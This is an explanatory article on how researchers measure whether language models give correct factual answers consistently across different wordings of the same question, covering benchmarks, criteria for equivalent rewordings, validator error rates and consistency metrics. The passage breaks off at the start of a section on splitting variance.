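# Measuring whether language models answer a factual question equally well however it is phrased

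## Questions with one correct answer and the ways they are asked

Many people now look up facts using large language models, which are computer programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A fixed-answer question is one with a single correct answer, regardless of who asks it or how they word it. For example, the capital of Germany is always Berlin. Such a question can be worded in many ways, and a model that answers one wording correctly may fail on another. To measure the difference, researchers ask about the same fact in different wordings and count how often the model answers correctly.

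Here is one fact, asked for in three ways:

- What is the capital of Germany?
- What is the capital of the country that borders both Denmark and Austria?
- Alex lands in Germany on a Monday morning, sleeps off the flight, and the next day takes a train to the country's capital to see an old friend. Which city is the train going to?

The plain version is a direct question, which is short, names its subject and asks for the fact outright. The Denmark-and-Austria version is an indirect question. It describes its subject instead of naming it, so the model has to identify Germany before it can answer "Berlin". An indirect question can also rely on an earlier sentence to identify its subject. The traveller version is an embedded question, which sits inside a longer story, message or request with several parts. It is also indirect, because its last sentence doesn't mention Germany.

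The contrast between the plain question and the traveller comes from Liu, Xiong and Schütze (2026), in *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models*. They criticise most tests of factual recall for naming the subject and asking outright, when people often introduce a subject first and refer back to it later. They write their prompts as c(e, n) followed by q(r, n). The context sentence c ties an entity e (Germany) to a person's name n (Alex). The query sentence q then asks for a relation r (the capital) and mentions only Alex, so the model has to keep track of the link between Alex and Germany to recall the right fact.

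### From a response to a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an agreed way of marking the responses. The tester sends the model a prompt, which consists of the question plus any instructions and worked examples. A judge, which may be a person, a simple program or another language model, then compares the model's response with the gold answer, the one the benchmark counts as correct. Accuracy is the number of correct responses divided by the number of questions.

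Methods of judging responses differ in strictness. Liu and colleagues let the model write at most ten tokens (words or pieces of words) and accept the response only if it begins with the gold answer. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), which introduced the PopQA question set, accepts a response that contains the gold answer anywhere. If the gold answer is "Berlin", the response "The capital is Berlin" passes the PopQA rule but fails Liu and colleagues' rule. Liu and colleagues put three worked examples before each question, which presumably leads most models to reply with only the name. A weakness of the PopQA rule is that it also accepts "either Bonn or Berlin".

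Newer benchmarks tend to use a language model as the judge. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a benchmark in which a ChatGPT judge gives each response one of three labels. A response is "correct" if it contains the whole gold answer and nothing that contradicts it. It is "incorrect" if it contradicts the gold answer, even with a hedge, so "either Bonn or Berlin" would most likely be marked incorrect. Anything else, such as "I don't know", is labelled "not attempted". The team read 300 marked responses, 100 for each label, and disagreed with the judge on two.

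The third label can change which model looks better. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 answered 57.0% of the recall questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 55.7%. But GPT-5 declined to answer 13.3% of the questions, compared with 1.9% for o3, and was right on 64.3% of those it attempted, compared with 58.2% for o3. The label also matters when the wording changes. If the traveller story makes a model decline, its accuracy falls as much as if it had answered Munich, though these are quite different failures.

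Gold answers can be wrong too. For SimpleQA, one paid trainer wrote each question and answer, a second answered it without seeing the first answer, and the team kept the question only if the two answers agreed. A third trainer then answered 1,000 of the remaining questions. After checking the mismatches by hand, Wei and colleagues estimated the benchmark's error rate at around 3%. Some questions were ambiguous, for example about whether the distance between two cities was by road or by air, and some reputable sources contradicted each other.

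In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) reviewed the same 4,326 questions and cut them to 1,000. They removed or corrected faulty gold answers and thinned out near-duplicates, such as the 119 questions asking when various Colombian municipalities were founded. With so many similar questions, a single gap in a model's knowledge is counted many times. They also had the original judge grade each response ten times, with the randomness turned up, and read the cases where its grades disagreed most. Correct answers with extra information caused trouble, as did near-miss numbers and partial refusals. This complicates comparisons between a bare question and one set in a story, because a chatty prompt may well draw a response with more extra information.

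### Recalling a fact and reading it

If the prompt opens with an encyclopedia paragraph saying that Berlin is the capital of Germany, a correct answer shows that the model can read the paragraph. Without it, the model has to rely on what it retained from training. Haas and colleagues call this parametric factuality, after the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The traveller story is long, but it still tests recall because it mentions Germany but not Berlin.

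Recall and reading are separate enough that a model can be good at one and poor at the other. In late-2025 results from Cheng and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9% on writing long answers faithful to a supplied document, about the same as the much stronger Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%). On recall, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 30.7% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4%. A finding about how wording affects reading therefore may not apply to recall, which is mainly what experiments on fixed-answer questions are meant to measure.

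### The main question sets

Five collections of questions turn up again and again in this research.

SimpleQA consists of 4,326 short questions, each with a single indisputable answer. The trainers who wrote them had to make the scope of each question specific enough to allow only one answer. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" has at least two good answers, Chicago and a law firm, so a trainer had to ask which city or which company. To make the questions hard, trainers could keep one only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models was wrong. GPT-4o scored 38.2% in 2024.

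PopQA has about 14,000 questions built from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Germany, capital, Berlin). The researchers chose 16 relations and wrote one question pattern for each. The pattern for capitals is "What is the capital of X?", which would produce "What is the capital of Germany?" from the triple above.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people get wrong because of common misconceptions, including one about what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. It scores answers for truthfulness rather than correctness and counts "No comment" as truthful, so a study of whether a model can produce the right answer has to score responses differently.

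*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Each question has four options, and in their tests of GPT-3, the researchers took the letter the model gave the highest probability as its answer. Random guessing scores about 25%, so a score of 40% is much less impressive on MMLU than on SimpleQA, where a guess is almost never right.

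GSM8K, introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), contains about 8,500 school arithmetic stories written by people. Each takes between two and eight steps to solve and has one number as its answer. Unlike the others, GSM8K requires little recall, because the story supplies the numbers. It belongs with them because its answers are just as fixed, and rewriting the whole story doesn't change the answer if the quantities stay the same.

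### Templates, natural wording and "out of distribution"

A templated input is a question made by filling names into a fixed sentence pattern. A naturalistic input is one that a real user wrote, or that somebody wrote to resemble a real user's. PopQA's researchers wanted to know which kinds of fact models remember, and the varied phrasing in existing sets made it hard even to tell which relation a question was about. Using one pattern per relation solves that problem. The drawback is that every question about a capital has the same phrasing, which many users would never type. Cheng and colleagues collected recall questions that reflect what users actually look up. One of them reads "kevin abstract hometown", and in that style the Germany question would be "germany capital".

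"Germany capital" is both naturalistic and direct, which shows that where a wording comes from is separate from how it reaches its subject. The two are easily confused. Liu and colleagues describe their contexts as naturalistic, and the sentences read like a story, but they come from templates, with one two-sentence pattern for each relation. In their English prompts about official languages, every traveller is on a business trip and has local government forms to complete. If accuracy drops on those prompts, the cause could be stories in general or the mention of forms. For GSM8K, by contrast, Cobbe and colleagues deliberately avoided problems that share a linguistic template.

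Researchers often call an unfamiliar wording "out of distribution", but the term is meaningful only if they say which distribution they mean. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark paper from image recognition, defines the term with respect to an assumed reference distribution. The wording "germany capital" is out of distribution relative to PopQA's 16 patterns but very ordinary as a search query. The traveller story resembles neither PopQA nor search traffic, but a model's training text probably contains many travellers arriving in capitals.

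Using the training text itself as the reference is difficult because most developers do not publish it, and it is so large and varied that it contains almost any style somewhere. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by using a small toy model trained only on machine-written children's stories, which should contain no typing errors. A typo is therefore new to that model, but nobody can claim this of a commercial chatbot.

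For larger models, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, use perplexity as a stand-in. For a text of N tokens u₁ to u_N,

PPL = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁ … uᵢ₋₁) )

where P is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. If every token gets a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. If every token gets one in a hundred, it is 100. The reasoning is that a model which has learned its training text well should find similar text predictable and dissimilar text surprising. Haller and colleagues checked this on OLMo, a family of models with public training text, and found that perplexity tracked closely how often a statement's word sequences occurred there. One of their rewordings shuffles a sentence into the manner of Yoda, the *Star Wars* character ("The capital of Germany, Berlin is"), which keeps the meaning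 and makes the form rare.

Rare names raise perplexity just as rare phrasings do, so a question about an obscure Colombian town will have higher perplexity than one about Germany in the same template. It is therefore safest to compare different wordings of the same fact. A good result on familiar wordings may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a model can look robust simply because the benchmark resembles its training text. Quiz questions about capitals are surely common in that text.

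### Why one wording is not enough

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly when asked directly, and 80 again when the same questions are asked as traveller stories. Their averages are the same, but model A may have got the same 80 facts right both times, while model B got 60 right both times, another 20 only when asked directly and the last 20 only in the story. Someone whose phrasing varies can count on A for 80 facts and on B for 60. But B gave the right answer at least once for all 100, so it would be odd to say that it lacks the facts it missed.

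Benchmark builders have sometimes checked whether wording changes overall results. The PopQA researchers tried various templates and found the results "fairly robust". Lin and colleagues paraphrased their questions and saw no substantial change in the truthfulness scores of GPT-3 and other models of that period. Because these are overall results, they would look the same whether every model were like A or every model were like B.

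Telling the two apart requires tracking each question across its wordings. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) does this for 13 models, with reworded questions from SimpleQA, TruthfulQA, GSM8K and a harder mathematics set. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% with the original wordings and 38.4% when each question was scored by its most frequent label across all wordings. Yet that label differed from the label on the original wording for 13.9% of the questions, and the model's answers received at least two different labels for 29.7%. Some of those changes were between "incorrect" and "not attempted", so the share of questions that moved between right and wrong is smaller than either figure.

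## When two wordings ask the same question

Counting the answers that change when a question is reworded makes sense only if both wordings ask the same question. If a rewording leaves out a number from the original, a model may well be right to change its answer or say that it can't answer. Testers therefore need a criterion for deciding which rewordings to keep. The main candidates can be roughly ordered so that each adds a requirement to the one before it.

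### Four criteria, from loose to strict

The loosest criterion is that both wordings have the same gold answer. If the original question is "What is the capital of Germany?", this rules out "What is the capital of France?" but allows "Which city hosted the 1936 Summer Olympics?", because the answer is also Berlin. It even allows "What is the capital?", as long as the tester still marks Berlin as correct.

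The rewording must also contain enough information to reach the answer. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) ask a model whether a reader who never saw the original would arrive at the same answer from the rewording alone. "What is the capital?" fails this test. The Olympics question still passes, since a well-informed reader would say Berlin, so the test is reliable only if whoever writes the rewordings only rephrases the original. The story about Alex travelling to the German capital passes too.

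Mutual entailment is a stricter test. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Questions are neither true nor false, so in practice researchers check that each question contains all the information in the other. "Which city is Germany's capital?" passes and the Olympics question fails. The traveller story also fails, because the direct question contains nothing about Alex or the train. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) gave its human annotators a similar rule. A rewording had to keep every important entity, relation and condition, add no new ones, and still ask for the same answer.

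The strictest criterion is that both wordings also require the same knowledge and the same reasoning steps. Thakur and colleagues use a GSM8K problem about four books, in which the second is 50 mm thick and the third is 5 mm thinner. A rewording could give the third book's thickness as 45 mm. Each version would still entail the other, because the difference between 50 and 45 is 5, but the model would no longer have to do the subtraction. Singh, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, found the same problem, which they call reasoning leakage, when they had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, reword questions. In one case, "five pen pals and stopped writing to two" became "the remaining 3".

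A study that embeds questions in stories can't use the strictest criterion. Even mutual entailment excludes every embedded question, so researchers can require only that both wordings have the same answer and give enough information to reach it. The study then also measures the effect of any extra text or extra step, and the researchers should say so.

### Hard cases

| Change | Example | Strictest criterion it meets |
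|---|---|---|
| Plain rewording | "Which city is Germany's capital?" | Same knowledge and steps |
| Unit conversion | "30 minutes" becomes "half an hour" | Mutual entailment |
| Description instead of a name | "Germany" becomes "the country that borders both Denmark and Austria" | Enough information |
| Irrelevant sentence | A remark about a barking dog precedes the question | Enough information |
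| Leading premise | "I think it's Munich, but what is the capital of Germany?" | Enough information |
| Answer options | "Is it Berlin, Bonn, Hamburg or Munich?" | Enough information |
| Changed numbers | "44 kiwis" becomes "51 kiwis" | None |
| Reversed relation | "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" becomes "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" | None |

Converting units usually keeps the question the same if the arithmetic is right. Thakur and colleagues accept "half an hour" for "30 minutes" but reject "72 hours" for "8 days", which is 192 hours. Their software, BenchDrift, can convert units, but they never tested this feature because their three benchmarks contained too few suitable questions. A correct conversion can still change the calculation. For example, changing 1.5 hours to 90 minutes removes a decimal. If the conversion changes the unit of the answer, the gold answer changes too.

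*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) checks paraphrases with a program that accepts one only if it contains exactly the same numbers as the original. This rule rejects some harmless changes. Singh and colleagues found different numbers in 13 of 400 rewordings and judged all 13 equivalent to the original, including "a decade" rewritten as 10 years. They also accepted "triple digits" rewritten as above 99, although that includes numbers with more than three digits, such as 1,000. The program also misses swapped numbers, because "Ann has 5 and Ben has 3" contains the same numbers as "Ann has 3 and Ben has 5".

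If a question describes a country instead of naming it, the model must also work out which country is meant. The two wordings pass a mutual entailment test only if the checker may use geography. Rare synonyms add a similar but smaller step. In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026), three annotators checked 328 reworded instructions for AI agents and judged nine faulty. All nine involved synonyms, such as "cackleberry" for "egg" and "love apple" for "tomato", which are real names that many people don't know.

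Researchers differ on how to classify added sentences that are irrelevant to the question. Singh and colleagues put "The neighbor's dog barked seven times that afternoon" before each question and classed this as a disturbance, separate from paraphrase. Thakur and colleagues list adding irrelevant text among the changes that preserve meaning. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) used irrelevant additions that were meant to look relevant. In their best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama-3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy on such problems fell for every model tested, by more than 65% for Microsoft's Phi-3-mini.

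The gold answer of 190 is surely right, but the kiwi sentence suggests a subtraction in a way that the barking dog doesn't, because people normally mention details that matter. Part of the drop probably comes from that suggestion, not just from the extra words. A leading premise does this more openly, by presenting a wrong answer without changing the right one.

Adding answer options to a question changes the task, because the model has to recognise Berlin instead of producing it and can score by guessing. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways…*, gave five models reasoning tasks as three types of question. Accuracy differed significantly between the types, and the number of options also affected it. It therefore seems best to treat the difference between multiple choice and free text as one of format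 and to exclude it from any measure of wording.

### Changed numbers and reversed relations

The main test in GSM-Symbolic changes the answers to the problems, though the paper often comes up in discussions of wording. Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates by replacing the names and numbers with blanks, then filled each one in 50 ways to make 5,000 new problems. They restricted what could go in the blanks, for example by requiring that a division give a whole number. They also read ten random samples from each template and looked again at any problem that fewer than two models answered correctly.

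Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, all from 2024 or earlier. Most did worse on the new problems than on the originals, although for some, such as GPT-4o, the drop was negligible. Changing the numbers lowered performance more than changing the names. They suggested that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training text instead of reasoning.

GSM-Symbolic fails even the loosest criterion because its gold answers change. The solution steps stay the same, but new numbers can make a problem harder, so a change in accuracy may not show sensitivity to surface detail. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the models, using a statistical method that allows each template its own level of difficulty. Only eight models showed a significant change. Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the new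 numbers in a similar range to the old ones, but Długosz and colleagues found that the new numbers were systematically larger. Once they allowed for this, half of the remaining effects were no longer significant.

Changing only the names in an arithmetic story is close to rewording it. If Oliver becomes Anna, the kiwi problem keeps its answer and its steps, although a sentence about Anna doesn't entail one about Oliver. The scale of criteria doesn't work for name changes, because changing the name in a recall question makes it ask for a different fact.

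Reversed relations look even more like one fact asked in two ways. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It could name the parent 79% of the time, which gave them 1,573 child-parent pairs. When they named the parent and asked for the child, GPT-4 succeeded for only 33% of the pairs, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name him as her son.

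The gold answers are different people, so these are two questions by any of the criteria. The reverse question may not have a single correct answer, because a mother can have several children. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) makes the related point that swapping the two names in a sentence doesn't always give a valid reverse of the fact.

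*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examines training methods that reduce the reversal problem. Even where these methods worked, the models appeared to store the forward and reverse directions of a fact as separate entries. However, the failure is less absolute than it seemed in 2023. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that letting 13 models reason before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and reverse questions were among those that gained most.

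### How researchers check rewordings

Faghih and colleagues measured how often answers change when a question is reworded. They had GPT-4.1-mini write the rewordings, each time with a hint to vary the structure, for example by reordering clauses, or to adopt a tone such as formal or casual. They then filtered the rewordings in several stages.

A program then removes near-copies. It counts the words that a rewording shares with the original, divides by the number of words in the shorter question, and keeps only rewordings that score below 0.8. "Which city is the capital of Germany?" shares five words with the six-word "What is the capital of Germany?", so it scores 5/6, or 0.83, and is removed. The program keeps "Which city is Germany's capital?" because it shares fewer words with the original.

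The rewording then goes through two checks on meaning. In the first, GPT-4.1-mini, now acting as the validator, answers yes or no to whether the two questions have the same intent and assumptions and could replace each other. In the second, a smaller model that specialises in entailment scores whether the original entails the rewording and whether the rewording entails the original, with a threshold of 0.75 in each direction.

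Finally, five annotators judged whether the two questions in each of 1,252 pairs "ask the exact same thing". Faghih and colleagues report that the annotators agreed with the automatic checks on 98.0% of pairs from TruthfulQA, 96.9% from SimpleQA, 94.6% from MATH-500 (the harder mathematics set), and 92.4% from GSM8K. Agreement may be lowest on GSM8K because its word problems contain more details that a rewording can lose.

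*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) gives the same numbers of pairs for the three sets it shares with Faghih and colleagues, and the same rates for SimpleQA and TruthfulQA. It is presumably reporting the same annotations, so it shouldn't count as a second confirmation. It does explain that the percentages measure agreement between a person and the automatic checks rather than between annotators, so some of the disagreements may be human errors.

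BenchDrift leaves all the checking to language models. Mistral-Large writes the rewordings, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B applies the test of the reader who never saw the original. An average of 20.2 rewordings per problem pass. Thakur and colleagues didn't compare the validator's decisions with human ones, which they name as a limitation. One of their main measures is the share of problems answered correctly in the original wording but wrongly in at least one rewording. It fell from 45.9% to 36.2% when Mistral-Large was used instead as both the validator and the judge of the answers. The ranking of the tested models by fragility barely changed, but the size of the effect depends on which model does the checking.

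Some of BenchDrift's changes, such as "content removal" and "added ambiguity", also seem to conflict with its own test. The change that turned the largest number of correct answers into wrong ones splits a problem into a series of smaller questions. The original book problem states how much thinner the third book is than the second, but in the paper's abridged example, the reworded version opens by asking for that difference. Microsoft's Phi-4 replied that it had insufficient information. Thakur and colleagues count this as an error, but the reply was correct if the full rewording left out the measurements.

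Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, require that the gold answer doesn't change and that the question keeps the information needed to reach it. They report that 99.8% of the cases they checked met this standard. The cases were 2,400 questions in which a program had added typos, deleted small words, or merged or split words, so the figure doesn't cover paraphrases. GPT-5 judged the questions and found five failures, in which the change damaged essential wording, such as "greater than" in a comparison or "of" between two quantities.

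Three experts labelled a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 on 94% of it. That is good agreement, but a judge that differs from experts in 6% of cases can't establish a failure rate of 0.2%. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases. Three annotators rated their quality from 1 to 5, and about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5. A 4 presumably means a good paraphrase, but it doesn't show whether the gold answer is still correct for the new wording.

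Other checks have found many more faulty rewordings. *SPENCE* (2026) rewords questions that people might put to a database, and human reviewers judged only a little over 85% of 300 pairs equivalent. Error rates vary between sets of rewordings, so people need to check each new set.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose that a fraction e of rewordings is faulty, that each question has k of them, and that the faults fall at random. The share of questions with at least one faulty rewording is then

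1 − (1 − e)^k

If a validator is right 98% of the time, 2% of rewordings are faulty. With 20 rewordings per question, about 33% of questions (1 − 0.98^20) would have at least one faulty rewording. At the 15% fault rate that *SPENCE* suggests, the share would be 96%.

The effect of faulty rewordings on a model's score depends on the statistic. If a model gets every faulty rewording wrong, a 2% fault rate lowers its average accuracy over the rewordings by at most two percentage points. But if a question counts as correct only when the model answers every wording correctly, the score can fall by up to 33 points. The actual drop is likely to be smaller, because faults probably cluster in questions that are hard to rephrase and a model will sometimes give the gold answer to a faulty rewording anyway.

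Faghih and colleagues' GSM8K results show the effect on real data, with an average of 8.44 rewordings per question. If the 7.6% disagreement with annotators is all due to faulty rewordings, about half of the questions would have at least one. They then repeated the analysis with GPT-5 as a second validator, keeping a rewording only if both models approved it. Agreement with people rose to about 97.7% and the average number of rewordings fell to 7.30, which would lower the share of affected questions to about 16%.

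Faghih and colleagues conclude that their findings hold under the stricter check, and for weaker models they clearly do. For GPT-3.5, the most common label differed from the label on the original wording for 12.7% of questions before the check and 12.8% after. But that share fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. Some of the fall may reflect the smaller number of rewordings. Still, faulty rewordings seem to account for a larger share of the apparent failures when a model makes few real ones, so tests of today's much stronger models need rewordings with fewer faults than these.

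A rewording can also change too little. Singh and colleagues had Qwen3-4B write two rewordings for each of 200 questions. For 138 of them (69%), the two rewordings were identical. For one-step arithmetic questions such as 8 × 6, the figure was 96%, perhaps because there are few ways to ask them. Eight GSM8K questions came back identical to the original, and a model that always gives the same response to the same text will necessarily look consistent on those. Another six of the 400 rewordings stopped mid-sentence.

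Faulty rewordings make a model look less consistent than it is, and duplicates make it look more consistent. These errors don't reliably cancel out. A strict check on meaning may well lead to more duplicates, since the easiest way to keep the meaning is to change very little. Faghih and colleagues' overlap limit removes near-copies of the original, but it doesn't compare the rewordings with one another, so a set of eight could contain the same sentence several times. Applying the same limit to every pair of rewordings would fix this.

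## Measures of accuracy and consistency across wordings

Once a model has answered every wording of every question, the tester has a table of right and wrong answers, with a row for each fact and a column for each wording. Researchers reduce such tables to a single number in about a dozen ways. In the invented table below, a model answers questions about four capitals, each worded in four ways, with 1 marking a correct answer and 0 an incorrect one. The model's accuracy ranges from 25% to 75%, depending on the definition.

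| Capital of | Original | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 | Rewording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Turkey | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Myanmar | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When asked for a country's capital, the model always answers Berlin for Germany and Yangon, the former capital, for Myanmar. It sometimes answers Toronto for Canada and Istanbul for Turkey.

### Five kinds of accuracy

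Let N be the number of facts and k the number of wordings of each fact, including the original. The entry for fact i under wording j is yᵢⱼ, with the original as wording 1, and pᵢ is the share of 1s in row i. Faghih and colleagues report five kinds of accuracy, which in this notation are:

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | (1/N) · Σ yᵢ₁ | 50% |
| Mean accuracy | (1/N) · Σ pᵢ | 56.25% |
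| Majority-vote accuracy | share of facts with pᵢ > 1/2 | 50% |
| Strict accuracy | share of facts with pᵢ = 1 | 25% |
| Any-wording accuracy | share of facts with pᵢ > 0 | 75% |

Mean accuracy is the average of the row averages. Pooling all the answers would give the same result here, but not when some facts have more rewordings than others. In the BenchDrift experiments of Thakur and colleagues, the number of rewordings per problem ranged from 3 to 92, so pooling would have counted a problem with 92 rewordings about thirty times as much as a problem with three.

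A majority vote can end in a tie. For Canada, the model gave two right answers and two wrong ones, which the table above counts as wrong. If the answer to the original wording breaks the tie, Canada counts as right and majority-vote accuracy rises to 75%. Using an odd number of wordings prevents ties, as long as the only labels are right and wrong.

Strict and any-wording accuracy are calculated across rows, so they differ from the scores of the worst and best columns. The columns score 50%, 50%, 75% and 50%, so even the worst single wording scores twice the strict accuracy of 25%. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, use column scores. They reword the instruction for a whole task, such as recognising homophones, and suggest that a developer who will use only one instruction should compare models by each model's score on its best instruction. A developer can choose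 a column in advance, but choosing the best wording for each row, as any-wording accuracy in effect does, requires already knowing the answers.

### Measures of change

The mismatch rate, also from Faghih and colleagues, is the share of facts for which the label on the original wording differs from the most frequent label across all wordings. None of the five accuracies directly shows how often the result changes with the wording. If ties count as wrong, Canada and Turkey are both mismatches, so the mismatch rate is 50%. But original and majority-vote accuracy are equal, because the majority vote changes Canada from correct to wrong and Turkey from wrong to correct.

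Conditional flip rates separate the two directions:

P(majority wrong | original right) and P(majority right | original wrong)

The model got two facts right in the original wording, but the majority vote is wrong on one of them (Canada), so the first rate is 50%. The second rate is also 50%, because the model got Turkey and Myanmar wrong in the original wording and the majority vote corrects only Turkey.

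Thakur and colleagues use a more sensitive criterion. Negative drift is the share of all facts that the model gets right in the original wording and wrong in at least one rewording. Positive drift is the share it gets wrong in the original and right in at least one rewording. Both are 25% in the example. One failure in twenty rewordings is enough for a fact to count towards negative drift, but it would hardly affect the majority vote.

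Drift has an exact relationship to strict and any-wording accuracy, which Thakur and colleagues call worst-case and best-case accuracy. Every fact belongs to exactly one of four groups. Let a be the share that the model gets right under every wording, b the share with negative drift, c the share with positive drift and d the share it never gets right. The reported score, meaning original accuracy, counts the facts that are right in the original wording, which are those in a and b. Therefore:

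- reported = a + b
- best = a + b + c = reported + positive drift
- worst = a = reported − negative drift

In the example, 75% = 50% + 25% and 25% = 50% − 25%.

The proof holds only if the original counts as one of the wordings. If worst-case accuracy requires correct answers only to the rewordings, Turkey counts as correct even though the model got the original wrong, and the score becomes 50% instead of 25%. Published papers are not always clear about which wordings they count. Thakur and colleagues include the original in their definitions, but the caption of their main results table mentions only the rephrasings. By Faghih and colleagues' definitions, the mismatch rate can never exceed the share of facts that receive at least two different labels, since a mismatch requires two different labels. Yet for Qwen-3 0.6B on SimpleQA, they report a mismatch rate of 9.1%, while only 8.2% of questions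 receive two or more labels. Presumably one of the two calculations left out the original.

The reported score also limits how large each drift rate can be. A model that scores 95% can gain at most 5 points from rewording but can lose up to 95. Thakur and colleagues' finding that strong models lose more than they gain is therefore partly a result of how drift is measured. Dividing negative drift (losses) by the reported score, and positive drift (gains) by the share of original questions answered wrongly, gives two rates that can each range from 0 to 100%.

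### Consistency without correctness

Pairwise agreement is the chance that two different wordings of the same fact, picked at random, are both right or both wrong. If the model gets cᵢ of the k wordings right, the agreement for that fact is

[cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) + (k − cᵢ)(k − cᵢ − 1)] / [k(k − 1)]

This gives 100% for Germany, 33% for Canada, 50% for Turkey and 100% for Myanmar, averaging about 71%. Myanmar scores as well as Germany even though the model never gets it right, and a model that answered every question wrongly under every wording would have perfect agreement. Measures of repeated attempts at one task have the same property. For example, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) defines outcome consistency as consistently succeeding or consistently failing.

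Faghih and colleagues also report a version called IID-mismatch, which is 1 − Σ Pₗ², where Pₗ is the share of a fact's wordings that receive label l. It is the chance that two wordings picked at random get different labels when the same wording can be picked twice. Because a wording always agrees with itself, IID-mismatch is lower than the disagreement rate for distinct pairs (22% against 29% in the example). Multiplying IID-mismatch by k/(k − 1), where k is the number of wordings, gives the rate for distinct pairs.

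Signed alignment is meant to measure correctness as well as consistency. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) compares a model's answers when each fact is asked about alone and as part of a longer query. The plain alignment score is the share of facts the model gets right both times or wrong both times. The signed score is the average over all facts, counting +1 if both answers are right, −1 if both are wrong and 0 if they differ. For the original and Rewording 1 in the example, the four facts score +1, 0, 0 and −1, so plain alignment is 50% and signed alignment is 0.

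However, the signed score contains no information about consistency beyond the two accuracies. Let r be the share of facts with both answers right, w the share with both wrong, and s and t the shares right only in the first or only in the second form. The two accuracies are r + s and r + t. Since the four shares add up to 1,

(r + s) + (r + t) − 1 = r − w = signed alignment

Models A and B, which each scored 80% on both the direct questions and the traveller stories, both have a signed alignment of 0.6. Plain alignment is 100% for A, which got the same facts right both times, but 60% for B. Ul Islam and colleagues found negative signed alignment in all 16 models they tested, and conclude that most of the agreement came from wrong answers. That is correct, but it is equivalent to saying that the average of the two accuracies was below 50%. Reporting r, w, s and t separately would give the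 reader all the information in both scores.

A table of 1s and 0s also hides whether the wrong answers are the same. The model could answer Yangon four times for Myanmar, or Yangon, Mandalay, Bangkok and Hanoi, and every measure so far would be unchanged. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) deals with this by counting how many different options a model chooses across a multiple-choice question and its five paraphrases. Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, use entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are:

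sensitivity = −Σ p_c ln p_c / ln C

Here C is the number of possible answers and p_c is the average probability of answer c across the wordings. With four options, a model that always chooses the same option scores 0, and a model that chooses a different option for each of four wordings scores 1. Errica and colleagues also define "consistency", but it compares different inputs that belong to the same category, so it does not measure agreement between wordings.

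Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, go further and detect changes even when the response stays the same. If wording xⱼ produces a response rⱼ of Lⱼ tokens, their index for one set of k wordings is

ψ = 1/(k(k − 1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) · |log( P(rⱼ | xᵢ) / P(rⱼ | xⱼ) )|

Suppose two wordings both produce the one-token response "Berlin", with a probability of 0.9 after one and 0.6 after the other. With natural logarithms, the index is |ln(0.6/0.9)|, or about 0.41, whereas measures based on the answers alone would show no change. Calculating the index requires the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Neither this index nor Errica and colleagues' sensitivity uses gold answers, so a model that confidently repeats one mistake gets an excellent score on both.

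### Splitting the variance

Romanou and colleagues divide the variation in a table of 1s and 0s into two parts. One comes from differences between facts and the other from differences between wordings of the same fact:

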